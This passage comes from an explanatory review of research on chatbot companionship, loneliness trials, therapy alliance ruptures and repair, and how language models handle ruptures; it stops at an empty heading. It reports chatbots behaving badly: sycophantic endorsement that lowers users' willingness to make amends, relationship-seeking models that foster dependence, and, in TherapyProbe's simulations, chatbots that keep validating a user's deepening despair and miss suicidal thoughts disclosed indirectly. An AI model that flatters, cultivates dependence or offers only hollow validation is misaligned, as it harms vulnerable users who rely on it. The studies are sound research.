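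People are polite to machines, so the 44% who said goodbye can't be taken as the share won over by a warm chatbot. In a separate study with one session, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which works out to about 28% of participants. Repeated contact seems to make a goodbye more likely, although the team did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Relationship-seeking models did not get more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones, because the rate was high at the coldest dose as well as the moderately warm ones.

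After four weeks, relationship-seeking had made no detectable difference to participants' emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People felt slightly better right after talking to the warmer models, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06). This effect is very small, but it runs against the common assumption that talking things over with a chatbot helps.

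The trial shows that a model's behavior can cause some separation distress and desire for further contact in ordinary adults within a month. It didn't test whether the model served as a secure base, so it doesn't show a full attachment bond. People who have spent two years with a companion they chose may be much more attached than anyone in the trial.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Trials that measured loneliness seem to contradict one another. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found a benefit. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, the researchers varied the chatbot's behaviour, and a friendly, empathetic version reduced loneliness most, while a deliberately useless one had no effect. The benefit appeared again when people used the friendly version for 15 minutes a day for a week.

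Attachment scores did not predict dependence in the OpenAI and MIT trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The trial's 981 participants used a chatbot for four weeks. The design combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026).

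In France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

In an observational study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least once, of whom 979 completed all four surveys.

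| Study | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Friendly chatbot, other chatbots, a person | Fell about as much with the friendly chatbot as with a person |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 2 weeks | Chatbot, another student, a journal | Fell only with another student |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Fourteen days without AI, one day without | Fell more in the longer break (0.10 standard deviations) |
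| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models | No clear difference in social health, which included loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text and two voices, three kinds of topic | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Daily personal conversations with AI, usual life | Rose |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | The same people every four months | Rose after increased use, on one of two measures |

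Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the trials compared. In the trials by Kirk et al. and Fang et al., everyone used a chatbot for the full month. Those trials can show whether one kind of chatbot makes people lonelier than another, but they would find no difference if all kinds made people equally lonely. The French trial compared personal use with ordinary life, so it can test whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier at all.

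The most positive result differs from the rest because it covers a shorter time. A pleasant 15-minute conversation can make someone feel less alone for the evening without changing how many friends they have. The French participants also found their AI conversations pleasant, but over the month they ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. Osmonbekov quotes Fréget's guess that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong rumination, making a person less inclined to go out or call someone.

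If rumination is the reason, the chatbot may matter less than the topic. Fréget's team told people to discuss personal matters every day, and in the British trial, emotional conversations also left people slightly worse off than political ones. A third group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the topic. The student trial did have a journal group, and neither the journal nor the chatbot reduced loneliness.

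The studies still disagree in part about emotional effects. Kirk and colleagues found that British participants who had emotional conversations with a model for a month were no worse off emotionally than those who had talked to it only once, whereas the French participants reported more depressed feelings than people living as usual. The British comparison was not randomized, and its participants had short, supervised chats with a model the researchers had chosen, while the French participants used whatever they liked for as long as they liked.

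The difference may also be smaller than it looks. The French trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), specified a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. With more than 12,000 people, a harm could be statistically clear but hardly noticeable to most of them. The participants also knew which group they were in, and they reported their own loneliness, meals and how often they had followed the instructions. Even so, the trial's random assignment and size make it the best evidence that daily personal conversations with general-purpose AI slightly harm the average adult.

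Surveys of what people choose to do are harder to interpret. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were becoming lonely may have used it more. Folk and Dunn found signs of both. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated after another four months. The second link rested on a single question about emotional isolation and did not appear with a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn warn against firm conclusions because the analysis was exploratory.

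The British trial found that the chatbot's manner affected dependence, but the OpenAI and MIT trial found no such effect. That trial tested an expressive voice, which is a weaker treatment than the British trial's use of a model that claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. It was also smaller, with about 330 people using each voice or text option, compared with about 800 on each side of the British comparison. It could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 or 0.15 standard deviations.

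### When a companion changes or disappears

The strongest signs of separation distress come from people who lost a chatbot they had chosen. In February 2023, Replika's developer removed erotic role play from the app. Users' companions kept the same names and faces but now rejected advances they had previously accepted, and many users felt they had lost somebody they knew.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the aftermath of a Replika update in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less than the original. In further studies, users of AI companions felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing various other products.

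This grief is better evidence of a bond with a particular figure than most questionnaires provide. Replika still offered conversation and comfort, so users who wanted only those had little reason to grieve. But users had also lost a sexual feature that some had paid for, and when a companion suddenly refuses someone's advances, the rejection may hurt as well as the change. In March 2023 the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

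When the companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users about losing their companions. Some were fairly indifferent, others grieved as they would for a person, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another service. People who answer a survey about losing a companion are probably more upset than those who don't, so the survey is a better guide to the range of reactions than to how common grief was.

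General-purpose assistants can provoke similar reactions. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, which many users found warmer, from ChatGPT's menu the same day. After an outcry, chief executive Sam Altman said within about a day that paying subscribers would get it back, and OpenAI restored it that month. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January. It said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which could be hundreds of thousands of people on a service as large as ChatGPT.

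Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their working routines around the model, and others described losing a companion. Anger at having no say in the decision helped turn private complaints into a protest. A writer whose prompts no longer work can have a grievance without feeling separation distress, so the size of the campaign is a poor measure of how many users were attached.

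The two withdrawals of GPT-4o are a poor test of whether abrupt endings hurt most, even though users had no notice in August and 15 days in February. The August loss lasted only days for paying users, while the February one was permanent. By February, most people who only casually liked GPT-4o had moved on, and those who remained were probably the most attached. Nobody seems to have measured the same users' distress on both occasions.

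Planned endings have been less upsetting, though the people studied were less attached. Participants whom Zhao and colleagues paid to give up AI for two weeks showed no significant change in emotional state. In the British trial, only 2 to 3.5% of those who said goodbye felt more negative about the model afterwards at most of the doses. At the coldest dose, 15.8% did, perhaps because a formal reply to a farewell feels like a snub.

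Neither study had a group that lost the chatbot without warning, so the prediction about abrupt endings has not been fairly tested, though it fits what has happened. Developers retire models often enough to test it. They could randomly assign users to get either a month's or a week's notice, then ask both groups how they are doing a month after the model is gone.

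## How alliances rupture and are repaired in therapy

Some ruptures end a therapy, but most are much milder. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) uses the term for serious breakdowns as well as minor tensions that patient and therapist are only vaguely aware of.

### A strain that both people contribute to

The New York psychologists Jeremy Safran and J. Christopher Muran based their account of ruptures on Bordin's definition of the alliance. A rupture can therefore be a disagreement about goals or tasks, or a loss of trust and respect. In a disagreement about goals, for example, a patient may want quick relief from panic attacks while her therapist thinks they should aim for insight.

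Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022), in *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, also explain ruptures by two conflicting needs, to feel connected to others and to act on one's own wishes. Patients who withdraw give up some of what they want in order to keep the connection, while those who confront the therapist insist on what they want and put the connection at risk.

Two people can produce a rupture together without either behaving badly. Suppose the therapist asks the woman who fears the underground to keep a diary of her trips but doesn't explain why. She thinks this is pointless, tells him it sounds helpful, and comes back a week later with an empty notebook. They might have avoided the rupture if he had explained the reason for the diary or she had objected to it.

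Therapists withdraw and confront too. A therapist who resents a complaint may change the subject or start to lecture. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 30 patients in which therapists of people with personality disorders tended to be more hostile and less clear than other therapists, but also gave more support. Their patients showed more rupture markers as well, and the comparison can't show who was reacting to whom.

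### What observers listen for

The Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS) is a manual for finding ruptures in recorded sessions. Observers note behaviours called markers and rate from 1 to 5 how much each affects the alliance. They also rate repair from 1 (the alliance got worse) to 5 (the pair repaired the rupture well). Cirasola, Szegedi and colleagues (2024), in *You can't really have a relationship with them*, used the 2022 version, which has three markers of withdrawal. They describe confrontation as complaint or criticism, resistance, and attempts to control the session. The lines in the table are invented for the woman with the empty notebook.

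| Type | What the patient does | What she might say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal | Masks her experience by appeasing the therapist | "No, the diary's a lovely idea. Thank you." |
| | Avoids the work with stories, abstractions or a new topic | "The trains? Did I tell you about my sister's kitchen?" |
| | Shuts down, with silence, denial or minimal answers | "Fine, I suppose." |
| Confrontation | Complains or criticises | "You're just reading these questions off a sheet." |
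| | Resists the task | "I'm not writing any of that down." |
| | Tries to control the session | "Stop asking about trains and tell me if I'll get better." |

A single marker of a rupture proves little, since a patient who claims to be fine may be telling the truth. Schenk and colleagues quote part of a session in which a therapist asks a 16-year-old with borderline personality disorder what is wrong, and the patient answers "I do not know" three times. The therapist finally says that they seem stuck and wonders aloud whether so many questions feel like pressure.

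### Why withdrawal is easy to miss

According to Safran and colleagues, patients often keep negative feelings about therapy to themselves because they fear the therapist's reaction. A patient can therefore withdraw while still thanking the therapist and agreeing with them. This is harder to notice than a complaint because thanks and agreement sound much the same whether or not the patient means them.

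Cirasola and colleagues followed a depressed 17-year-old they call Morgan, whose psychodynamic therapy failed. Masking was the most prominent of her three withdrawal markers, averaging 4.3 out of 5. On a questionnaire, she rated the alliance 61 out of 84 at six weeks and 56 at twelve, while her therapist rated it 50 and 42. She attended seven of 28 planned sessions and then stopped coming without telling him. Her ratings alone would have suggested a reasonably good alliance. The team picked a case that had ended badly, so the study can't show how often a decent score hides a withdrawal.

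Other studies suggest that it isn't rare. In one, five patients reported ruptures in 42% of their 151 sessions, while judges who read the transcripts found them in 77%. Patients and judges showed no significant tendency to identify the same sessions. In another study, of 30 patients, therapists reported ruptures in 43% of sessions and patients in only 19%. Therapists evidently notice some of what patients leave out, or see problems where patients see none.

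Estimates of how common ruptures are depend heavily on the method. Studies that looked for falls in patients' alliance scores found ruptures in 25% to 68% of cases. Muran and colleagues cite research in which observers found withdrawal in every session and confrontation in 43% to 91%. But when Schenk's team applied the 3RS to the complete treatments of ten adolescents with borderline personality disorder, they found no rupture of either kind in 28% of sessions.

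In *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher*, Muran (2019) admits that he and his colleagues have wavered over the word "rupture", and criticises the number of competing terms. Other writers have used more than 20, including "impasse", "misattunement" and "resistance". Muran and colleagues concede that there is too much confusion about what a rupture is. If observers can find a withdrawal in every session, some of what they count is probably ordinary hesitation.

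### How therapists repair a rupture

Repair starts when the therapist notices the strain, sometimes because he feels bored or irritated. He asks the patient how she sees it and accepts his share of responsibility, without telling her that she misunderstood. Then he can change the task or explore the wish behind her reaction. Muran and colleagues stress that real repairs are less orderly than this sequence.

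An immediate repair aims to get the work going again. With advice from 12 experts in cognitive behavioural therapy, Muran's group set out three ways to do this when patient and therapist disagree about a task or goal. In the case of the empty notebook, the therapist could replace the diary with a one-word text message after each trip, without discussing why. He could ask what got in the way, learn that she saw no point in writing, and plan another exercise with her. Or he could explain that people often remember frightening trips as worse than they were and that notes would let her check, and she might then agree to keep the diary.

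In an exploratory repair, which Muran and colleagues call "expressive", the therapist uses the same notebook to find out what the patient wants and why she didn't ask for it. He says he may have pushed the diary on her, and asks whether she felt able to refuse. The question makes her anxious, so she says it was fine and starts talking about work. This kind of second withdrawal is common. When he comes back to the question, she admits that she thought he would be disappointed in her, and eventually tells him that the diary doesn't help. She has now disagreed with him openly and seen that he can accept it. When the rupture is a confrontation, exploring it tends to move the patient from anger to hurt. For example, a patient who has been attacking the therapist may say it is painful not to feel heard.

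Safran and colleagues describe a real patient, Liz, a 26-year-old with depression and a history of relationships with domineering men. Her therapist noticed that he kept asking her concrete questions to keep things running smoothly, and he told her so instead of asking another. She replied that he was the doctor and in charge. In the next session, she described how she worked out what men wanted, gave it to them and then felt resentful. Her deference had looked like cooperation, and talking about it revealed something close to a transference pattern. Safran and colleagues chose this case themselves, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a test of it.

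In *Clinical Consensus Strategies to Repair Ruptures in the Therapeutic Alliance*, Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) asked 134 expert therapists, nominated by their peers, to rate responses to difficult moments in therapy. The therapists agreed on validating the patient's experience and exploring the rupture in the session where it happens, and thought it better to leave wider patterns in the patient's life for later. Safran and colleagues likewise warn against frequent transference interpretations.

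Little direct evidence shows that these steps are the ones that work. *Testing the alliance rupture repair model on two cases* compared a successful repair with an unsuccessful one and found more acceptance, validation and curiosity in the successful case. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, propose making repair the main treatment for some patients, an addition for others, and no part of therapy for the rest, but say this scheme still needs testing.

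### Whether repair makes patients better

In 2018 Eubanks, Muran and Safran pooled 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29 between rupture repair and a good outcome (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47). *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, a 2019 book chapter, gives the equivalent d as 0.62, which means the average patient with a repaired rupture would do better than about 73% of the comparison patients. The 2011 article of the same title had found a similar correlation, 0.24, in three studies with 148 patients.

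Neither figure shows that repair caused the improvement. Many of these studies inferred repairs from alliance scores that fell and then recovered, without observing the repairs themselves. One study defined a rupture as a fall of at least one point, and a repair as a return to within a quarter of a point of the earlier score three to five sessions later. A recovery in the score would count as a repair even if it happened only because the patient's depression had lifted.

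Patients who are easier to treat may also have more repairs. In another of the three early studies, patients with more severe personality problems at the start had fewer episodes of rupture and repair. Patients who drop out also have no later sessions in which to repair a rupture.

The 2018 analysis found a correlation of 0.13 between repair and improvement when researchers measured repair early in treatment, compared with 0.38 when they measured it over the whole course. Schenk and colleagues find this encouraging, since later sessions may depend less on the problems patients arrived with. But the same difference would appear if improvement led to repair, because more patients have improved by the later sessions.

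Studies of training therapists in repair come closer to an experiment, and their results are weaker. Six studies with 276 trainees compared the outcomes of the trainees' patients with those of other therapists' patients. The correlation between training and better outcomes was 0.11, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.30, so training may make no difference. The 2011 article reported a small but statistically significant benefit of 0.15 in seven studies. Training seemed to help more in short treatments and in samples with fewer personality disorders. The second finding fits the theory poorly, because patients with personality disorders tend to have more ruptures and so should have more to gain.

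Training could also fail because therapists don't learn much from it. After one programme, most of the therapists had not reached basic competence in the therapy, and some of their skills had got worse. An experiment by Safran's team is a better test of repair itself, though only of its effect on dropout. The team identified patients whose treatment seemed likely to fail and offered them a change. They randomly assigned those who accepted to a therapy focused on ruptures or to another standard therapy, and more patients stayed in the rupture-focused therapy. Safran and his colleagues developed that therapy and also carried out both meta-analyses.

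### Whether a repaired rupture is better than none

Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) raises the possibility that a repaired rupture does patients more good than a relationship with no ruptures. In theory, a patient who expects disagreement to end a relationship can learn otherwise only by disagreeing with someone who then stays. Muran and colleagues compare this to the work of the psychologist Ed Tronick, who found parents and infants out of step as much as 70% of the time and thought that getting back in step builds resilience.

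The 2018 correlation can't settle the question, partly because published summaries describe the comparison group differently. The 2019 chapter says it was made up of patients with unrepaired ruptures. Drug and Alcohol Findings and *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* say it also included patients without ruptures. In a mixed group, the patients with unrepaired ruptures could lower the average even if patients without ruptures did as well as those whose ruptures were repaired.

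A newer meta-analysis, *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026), pooled four studies with 301 patients and found that more frequent or intense ruptures were associated with worse outcomes (r = −0.21). Babl and colleagues could not separate repaired ruptures from unrepaired ones, and another 23 studies met their other criteria but did not report the correlation they needed. They also note that doing badly in therapy may lead to more ruptures. In one of the four studies, young people with borderline personality disorder who had more ruptures late in therapy improved more in their social lives (r = 0.30) but less in their symptoms (r = −0.43).

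A fair test would take patients who were equally ill at the start and compare those who had no rupture, a repaired rupture or an unrepaired one. Patients with no rupture would be hard to find if nearly every session contains some withdrawal, and a few of them might turn out to be like Morgan. The evidence so far favours repairing a rupture over ignoring it, but gives therapists no good reason to provoke one.

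### Predictions for chatbots

If alliances with chatbots work like those with therapists, ruptures will occur even when the chatbot is polite and competent, because it will sometimes misjudge what a user wants. People who read the transcripts should also find more ruptures than users report.

Many of these ruptures will look like compliance. A user who finds a breathing exercise useless might thank the chatbot, promise to try it, and close the app. But if patients comply mainly because they fear a therapist's reaction, users who don't fear a chatbot's reaction should complain more openly than patients do.

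A chatbot that never causes friction will lack one way of helping people change. Someone like Liz, who habitually gives other people what they want, would get no practice in disagreeing if the chatbot always agreed with her. After several months, she should be no better at objecting to a friend's plans. She should make more progress with a chatbot that sometimes keeps to a reasonable suggestion, detects when she goes along with it half-heartedly, and asks what she dislikes about it. This is the least certain of the three predictions because it assumes that repair itself helps people change. An agreeable chatbot could still help her in other ways, such as by teaching her an exercise for panic.

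## How language models handle ruptures

Some ruptures with chatbots have the same causes as ruptures in therapy, such as a misunderstanding. Others have causes that occur only with software, such as an overnight change in the chatbot's personality.

### What causes a rupture with a chatbot

In Bernaerts's survey, 11% of respondents from the general public reported a bad experience with a chatbot. Mostly, they had felt misunderstood, received flattery or wrong information, or found that the chatbot kept returning to unwanted topics. The figure probably leaves out most minor strains, because few people would remember them as bad experiences. Nobody seems to have coded ordinary chatbot conversations with the 3RS and then asked the same users about ruptures, so we don't know whether coders would find more ruptures than users report.

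Chatbots can also give advice too early. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, every therapist thought the chatbots gave a lot of advice, which is not typical in therapy, and they found some of it directive or generic. In one scenario, a client's girlfriend had been angry, and the chatbot Pi told the client that they deserved someone who respected them. One therapist thought this might be unfair to the girlfriend, given how little information Pi had. But some students in Xu's diary study wanted a guide, so early advice probably strains the alliance only with people who wanted something else first.

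There is less evidence about lost memory. A user might persuade a chatbot to stop suggesting breathing exercises, then be given another the next day because the new conversation has no record of the repair. Memory made little difference to most outcomes in the British trial of relationship-seeking behaviour. Forgetting may therefore matter mainly to people who have agreed on something with the chatbot or are already attached to it, like the Claude users who kept files of shared memories.

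Studies of users offer more evidence on abrupt refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), based on interviews with users and mental health professionals, found that people experienced a refusal as a sudden withdrawal of support. A conversation that had felt attentive turned impersonal, and users took the wording as a sign of whether they had done something wrong. One user preferred how Replika apologised and said it was still learning to talk about the topic. That wording is kinder, but it misleads users if the developer has deliberately blocked the topic.

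*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the damage from such moments "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and quotes users who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". It is a conceptual paper, so it doesn't show how often a scripted referral to a crisis line leaves someone worse off. Repeating the script still seems to be a mistake, because according to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), users either escalate or leave when a chatbot gives the same refusal word for word. The paper recommends keeping the refusal but also acknowledging what the user said and offering a next step. A therapist who can't help with something would normally do the same.

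An update can cause a rupture that the chatbot cannot repair, because the developer made the change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes the grief that some users feel and how users' responses depend on whether they think the change is reversible. Users who believed their companion was intact but constrained kept trying to get it back, and some called it "lobotomized". Those who thought it was gone for good tended to reflect on the relationship and move on.

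### Clinicians and three models read the same scripts

Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models with clinicians in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* They wrote 21 conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot, each about five turns long and containing one or more rupture markers adapted from the 3RS. The 22 clinicians, some still in training, read seven conversations each. They named the type of rupture, said how they would repair it, and rated a repair written by each of ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

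In the table, "category" means one of six broad types of rupture and "marker" one of 14 specific ones.

| | Category matched | Marker matched | Average rating of repairs | Strategies chosen most often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 90.5% | 2.88 | Validating the user's defensiveness (10 of 21), inviting thoughts and feelings (7) |
| Claude | 100% | 95.2% | 3.14 | Acknowledging the chatbot's own part (6), validating defensiveness (5) |
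| Gemini | 100% | 100% | 2.95 | Changing the task or goal (11) |
| Clinicians | 73.4% | 55.8% | Not rated | A wide mix, using all ten strategies in the manual |

The models' perfect score on categories doesn't show that they detect ruptures better than clinicians do. The team wrote each conversation to contain particular markers and gave the models the manual's definitions. The models only had to work out what the scriptwriter had intended, which is much easier than noticing that a real person has begun to pull back. Every conversation also contained a rupture, and the instructions implied that one was present, so the test couldn't show whether a model would report ruptures where there were none.

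Clinicians familiar with the 3RS manual chose the scripted category in 80% of cases, compared with 64% for the other clinicians. Years of experience made no clear difference. In one conversation scripted as a form of confrontation, all seven clinicians saw withdrawal instead, which makes the script's label at least doubtful.

Clinicians also considered things the labels leave out. One remarked that short answers may be normal for a particular user rather than a sign of rupture. Lee and colleagues report that the models, by contrast, quoted a phrase and matched it to a category without expressing doubt. The prompt may partly explain this, since it asked only for a one-sentence explanation of each marker.

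The models' repairs got an average rating of 2.99, which the team describes as moderately effective. Claude did better than ChatGPT in a direct comparison, but the overall difference between the three models was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Ratings varied by conversation, and no model was best in all of them.

The clinicians most often complained that the models moved on to solutions before the user had said much about what was wrong. Some replies also assumed feelings the user had not expressed, or sounded like a textbook. Still, several clinicians thought the replies were a reasonable first move after a rupture, and some said none of the replies would have made the rupture worse. The models often began with validation, as the clinicians did, but the clinicians went on to ask questions, explain their reasoning and adjust the plan.

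The models' range of strategies may be wider than the study suggests, because each model had to choose one strategy per conversation while a clinician could describe several. Nobody rated the clinicians' own repairs, so a human reply might also have scored about 3. The clinicians appear to have known that the replies came from AI, and eight of the 22 had a negative view of its use in counselling. The ratings are good evidence that clinicians saw room for improvement, but they don't measure how far the models fall short of a therapist.

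### ALLY, a simulated counsellor that repairs ruptures

A single reply can't show whether a repair works, because the user never responds to it. In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built ALLY, a simulation that continues the conversation by having language models play both the client and the counsellor. They generated 228 complete sessions.

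One simulated client is Laura, a 49-year-old daycare worker who forgot to bring a film she had promised the children and now thinks she is the worst instructor there. Before the session, ALLY uses Luborsky's relationship themes to write down what Laura expects from other people. She fears that anyone who hears about a mistake will try to improve her work instead of helping with her harsh self-criticism.

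ALLY turns this fear into triggers, which the counsellor never sees. Each trigger describes a type of counselling move and two ways of making it, one that would hurt the client and one that would feel safe. For example, proposing an exercise hurts Laura if it sounds like remedial training, but not if the counsellor explains that it is an optional way to look at how she labels herself.

The client also has a hidden alliance state, which is intact, slightly ruptured (ALLY calls this "micro"), seriously ruptured ("major") or under repair. After each remark by the counsellor, a model with access to the client's triggers scores how far the remark hit one of them. Fixed rules then update the state. A partial hit causes a micro rupture. A clear hit, or another hit during a micro rupture, causes a major one. The state determines how openly the client replies.

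Laura's counsellor asks which part of her job she would like to look at and suggests planning activities. She answers, "I don't know. Maybe planning activities." Her hidden state is now a micro rupture, but her answer sounds cooperative. The counsellor's side of ALLY includes an observer that reads only the dialogue and must cite evidence from it, and the observer finds no problem. The counsellor then asks what good planning would look like, and Laura says, "Never mind. I'm probably just bad at this anyway." The observer detects this major rupture.

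The counsellor checks in for one turn after a micro rupture. After a major one, it pauses the exercise and works through four repair goals: attend to the shift, explore what felt difficult, acknowledge its own contribution, and agree on how to continue. When the counsellor asks Laura how the question felt, she says the conversation had turned from her self-criticism to doing her job better. Since that explains the problem, the counsellor skips further exploration and admits that it steered her towards planning. They agree to go back slowly to the day of the forgotten film, and she asks it to check with her before changing direction.

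ALLY records these wishes and rewrites the remaining plan. Laura was going to place her work on a scale of competence. Instead, she draws a line from one forgotten film to being the worst instructor and looks at how quickly she jumps from one to the other. By the end she can see the jump more clearly, though the harsh thought still feels true.

Across the 228 sessions, the observer detected 57 of 59 major ruptures within two turns (96.6%) and 95 of 117 micro-ruptures (81.2%). It raised a false alarm in 0.5% of the turns without a rupture. Of the 57 major ruptures counted for repair, 55 ended with the alliance intact.

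Twenty licensed therapists then judged 20 episodes, with five therapists rating each one. They used scales from 1 to 5, where 3 meant moderately plausible or appropriate and 4 meant plausible or appropriate. Their average ratings were 3.72 for the realism of the rupture, 3.52 for the repair plan, 3.54 for the counsellor's responses, 3.58 for the client's responses and 3.63 for the revised plan. The therapists did not rate any episodes from real therapy for comparison.

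The detection rates are hard to interpret because the client and the counsellor follow the same account of ruptures. ALLY instructs each client to show strain through particular 3RS markers, and the observer looks for similar signs of withdrawal or confrontation. The software also checks the client's replies during a rupture and rewrites those that don't display the assigned marker well enough. It sets a higher standard for major ruptures than for micro ones, which may partly explain why the observer found more of the major ones. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that real clients may show strain less clearly and warn against applying the rates to real clients.

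The repair rate has a similar weakness. Under ALLY's rules, the alliance recovers when the counsellor responds to the strain in certain ways and avoids hurting the client again for at least two turns. A counsellor that takes these steps will therefore repair the simulated alliance, whether or not the same steps would help a real person. The simulation shows that a language model can carry out a repair over several turns and remember what it agreed to. Researchers would have to test the observer on transcripts of real therapy to find out whether it would detect a problem with someone like Morgan, who rated her alliance fairly well and then stopped coming.

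### Failures that build up over many turns

Laura's rupture developed over two questions, but some problems take much longer to appear. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) searched for these slower problems by having a simulated patient talk to three small open-source mental health chatbots. At each turn, the patient could seek validation, express more distress, test boundaries, resist, reveal a crisis or continue the conversation. A search program explored many versions of each conversation, concentrating on those that led to failures while still trying new ones.

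It found 67 distinct ways for a conversation to go wrong. In 19 of them, the largest group, the chatbot kept validating negative thoughts without offering another perspective or a way to cope. In one example, the patient starts out feeling down, says by the fifth turn that everyone would be better off without her, and by the twelfth sees no point in continuing. Each time, the chatbot tells her that her feelings are painful, understandable or valid. The first of these replies would be fine by itself, but together they give her no help as her despair worsens.

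The three chatbots gave appropriate crisis resources in 85% to 92% of tests when asked directly about suicide. All three failed when the patient revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. This is a good reason to test whole conversations as well as single replies.

Six of the 67 failures were ruptures in which dismissive replies or changes of topic gradually eroded the patient's trust. The program gave validation failures twice the weight of ruptures when deciding where to search, so the low count doesn't show that such ruptures are rare. The patient could also choose to escalate her distress, so the simulation may have contributed as much to her decline in the example as the chatbot did. Three practitioners reviewed 12 of the transcripts and found the endless validation concerning, rating its severity 3.8 out of 5 on average. Chandra and colleagues say that their results are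 not definitive evidence of harm to real people.

They suggest that after a set number of validating replies in a row, a chatbot should have to offer another perspective or a coping suggestion. This rule could produce the premature advice that clinicians disliked in Lee and colleagues' study. They also think chatbots can't genuinely repair a serious rupture and should guide the user to human support instead. Their simulation didn't test that claim, and ALLY's designers are evidently more hopeful. Referring the user to a person is safer when someone is in danger, but unnecessary when a user just dislikes a breathing exercise.

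### Sycophancy as a way of avoiding ruptures

A chatbot can end almost any friction by agreeing at once. Suppose the woman who fears the underground tells a chatbot that its diary exercise is pointless. A sycophantic model says she is absolutely right, apologises and suggests something else. This ends the disagreement, but nobody has found out whether she dislikes writing, saw no reason for the diary, or is afraid of what her notes would show. Changing the task can be a proper repair, but if the model would have dropped any exercise she objected to, she has learned nothing about whether this one was worth doing.

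The clinicians in Lee and colleagues' study disagreed about sycophancy. One said it helps when a user needs validation, while another associated excessive agreement with avoidance. A third suggested letting the user stop for the day but arranging to return to the subject later. Training models on ratings probably favours quick apologies.

The best experiments on sycophantic replies concern quarrels with other people, not with the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then randomly assigned 2,405 Americans to receive replies that either endorsed or disapproved of one side's conduct in a conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. In another, they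 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed participants' ratings, compared with the disapproving ones.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style of reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
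| Their own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. This may be partly because the endorsing replies mentioned the other person less often. Replies influenced people even when they knew an AI had written them, and a neutral style influenced them as much as a warm one. People nevertheless rated the endorsing replies as better and said they would be more likely to come back for advice.

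Because the experiments had no neutral replies, some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took replies meant to be neutral as agreement, so a neutral comparison would be hard to create. They also measured people's intentions straight after reading or chatting, not whether anyone later made peace. The smaller effect in the live chats is probably the better guide to ordinary use, since those participants were discussing their own lives.

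These results offer some indirect support for the prediction about chatbots that never cause friction. If a single agreeable conversation can make someone less willing to make up after a quarrel, months of agreement could plausibly leave a person like Liz no better at handling disagreement. But nobody appears to have tested this over months.

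## How a user's attachment can be exploited

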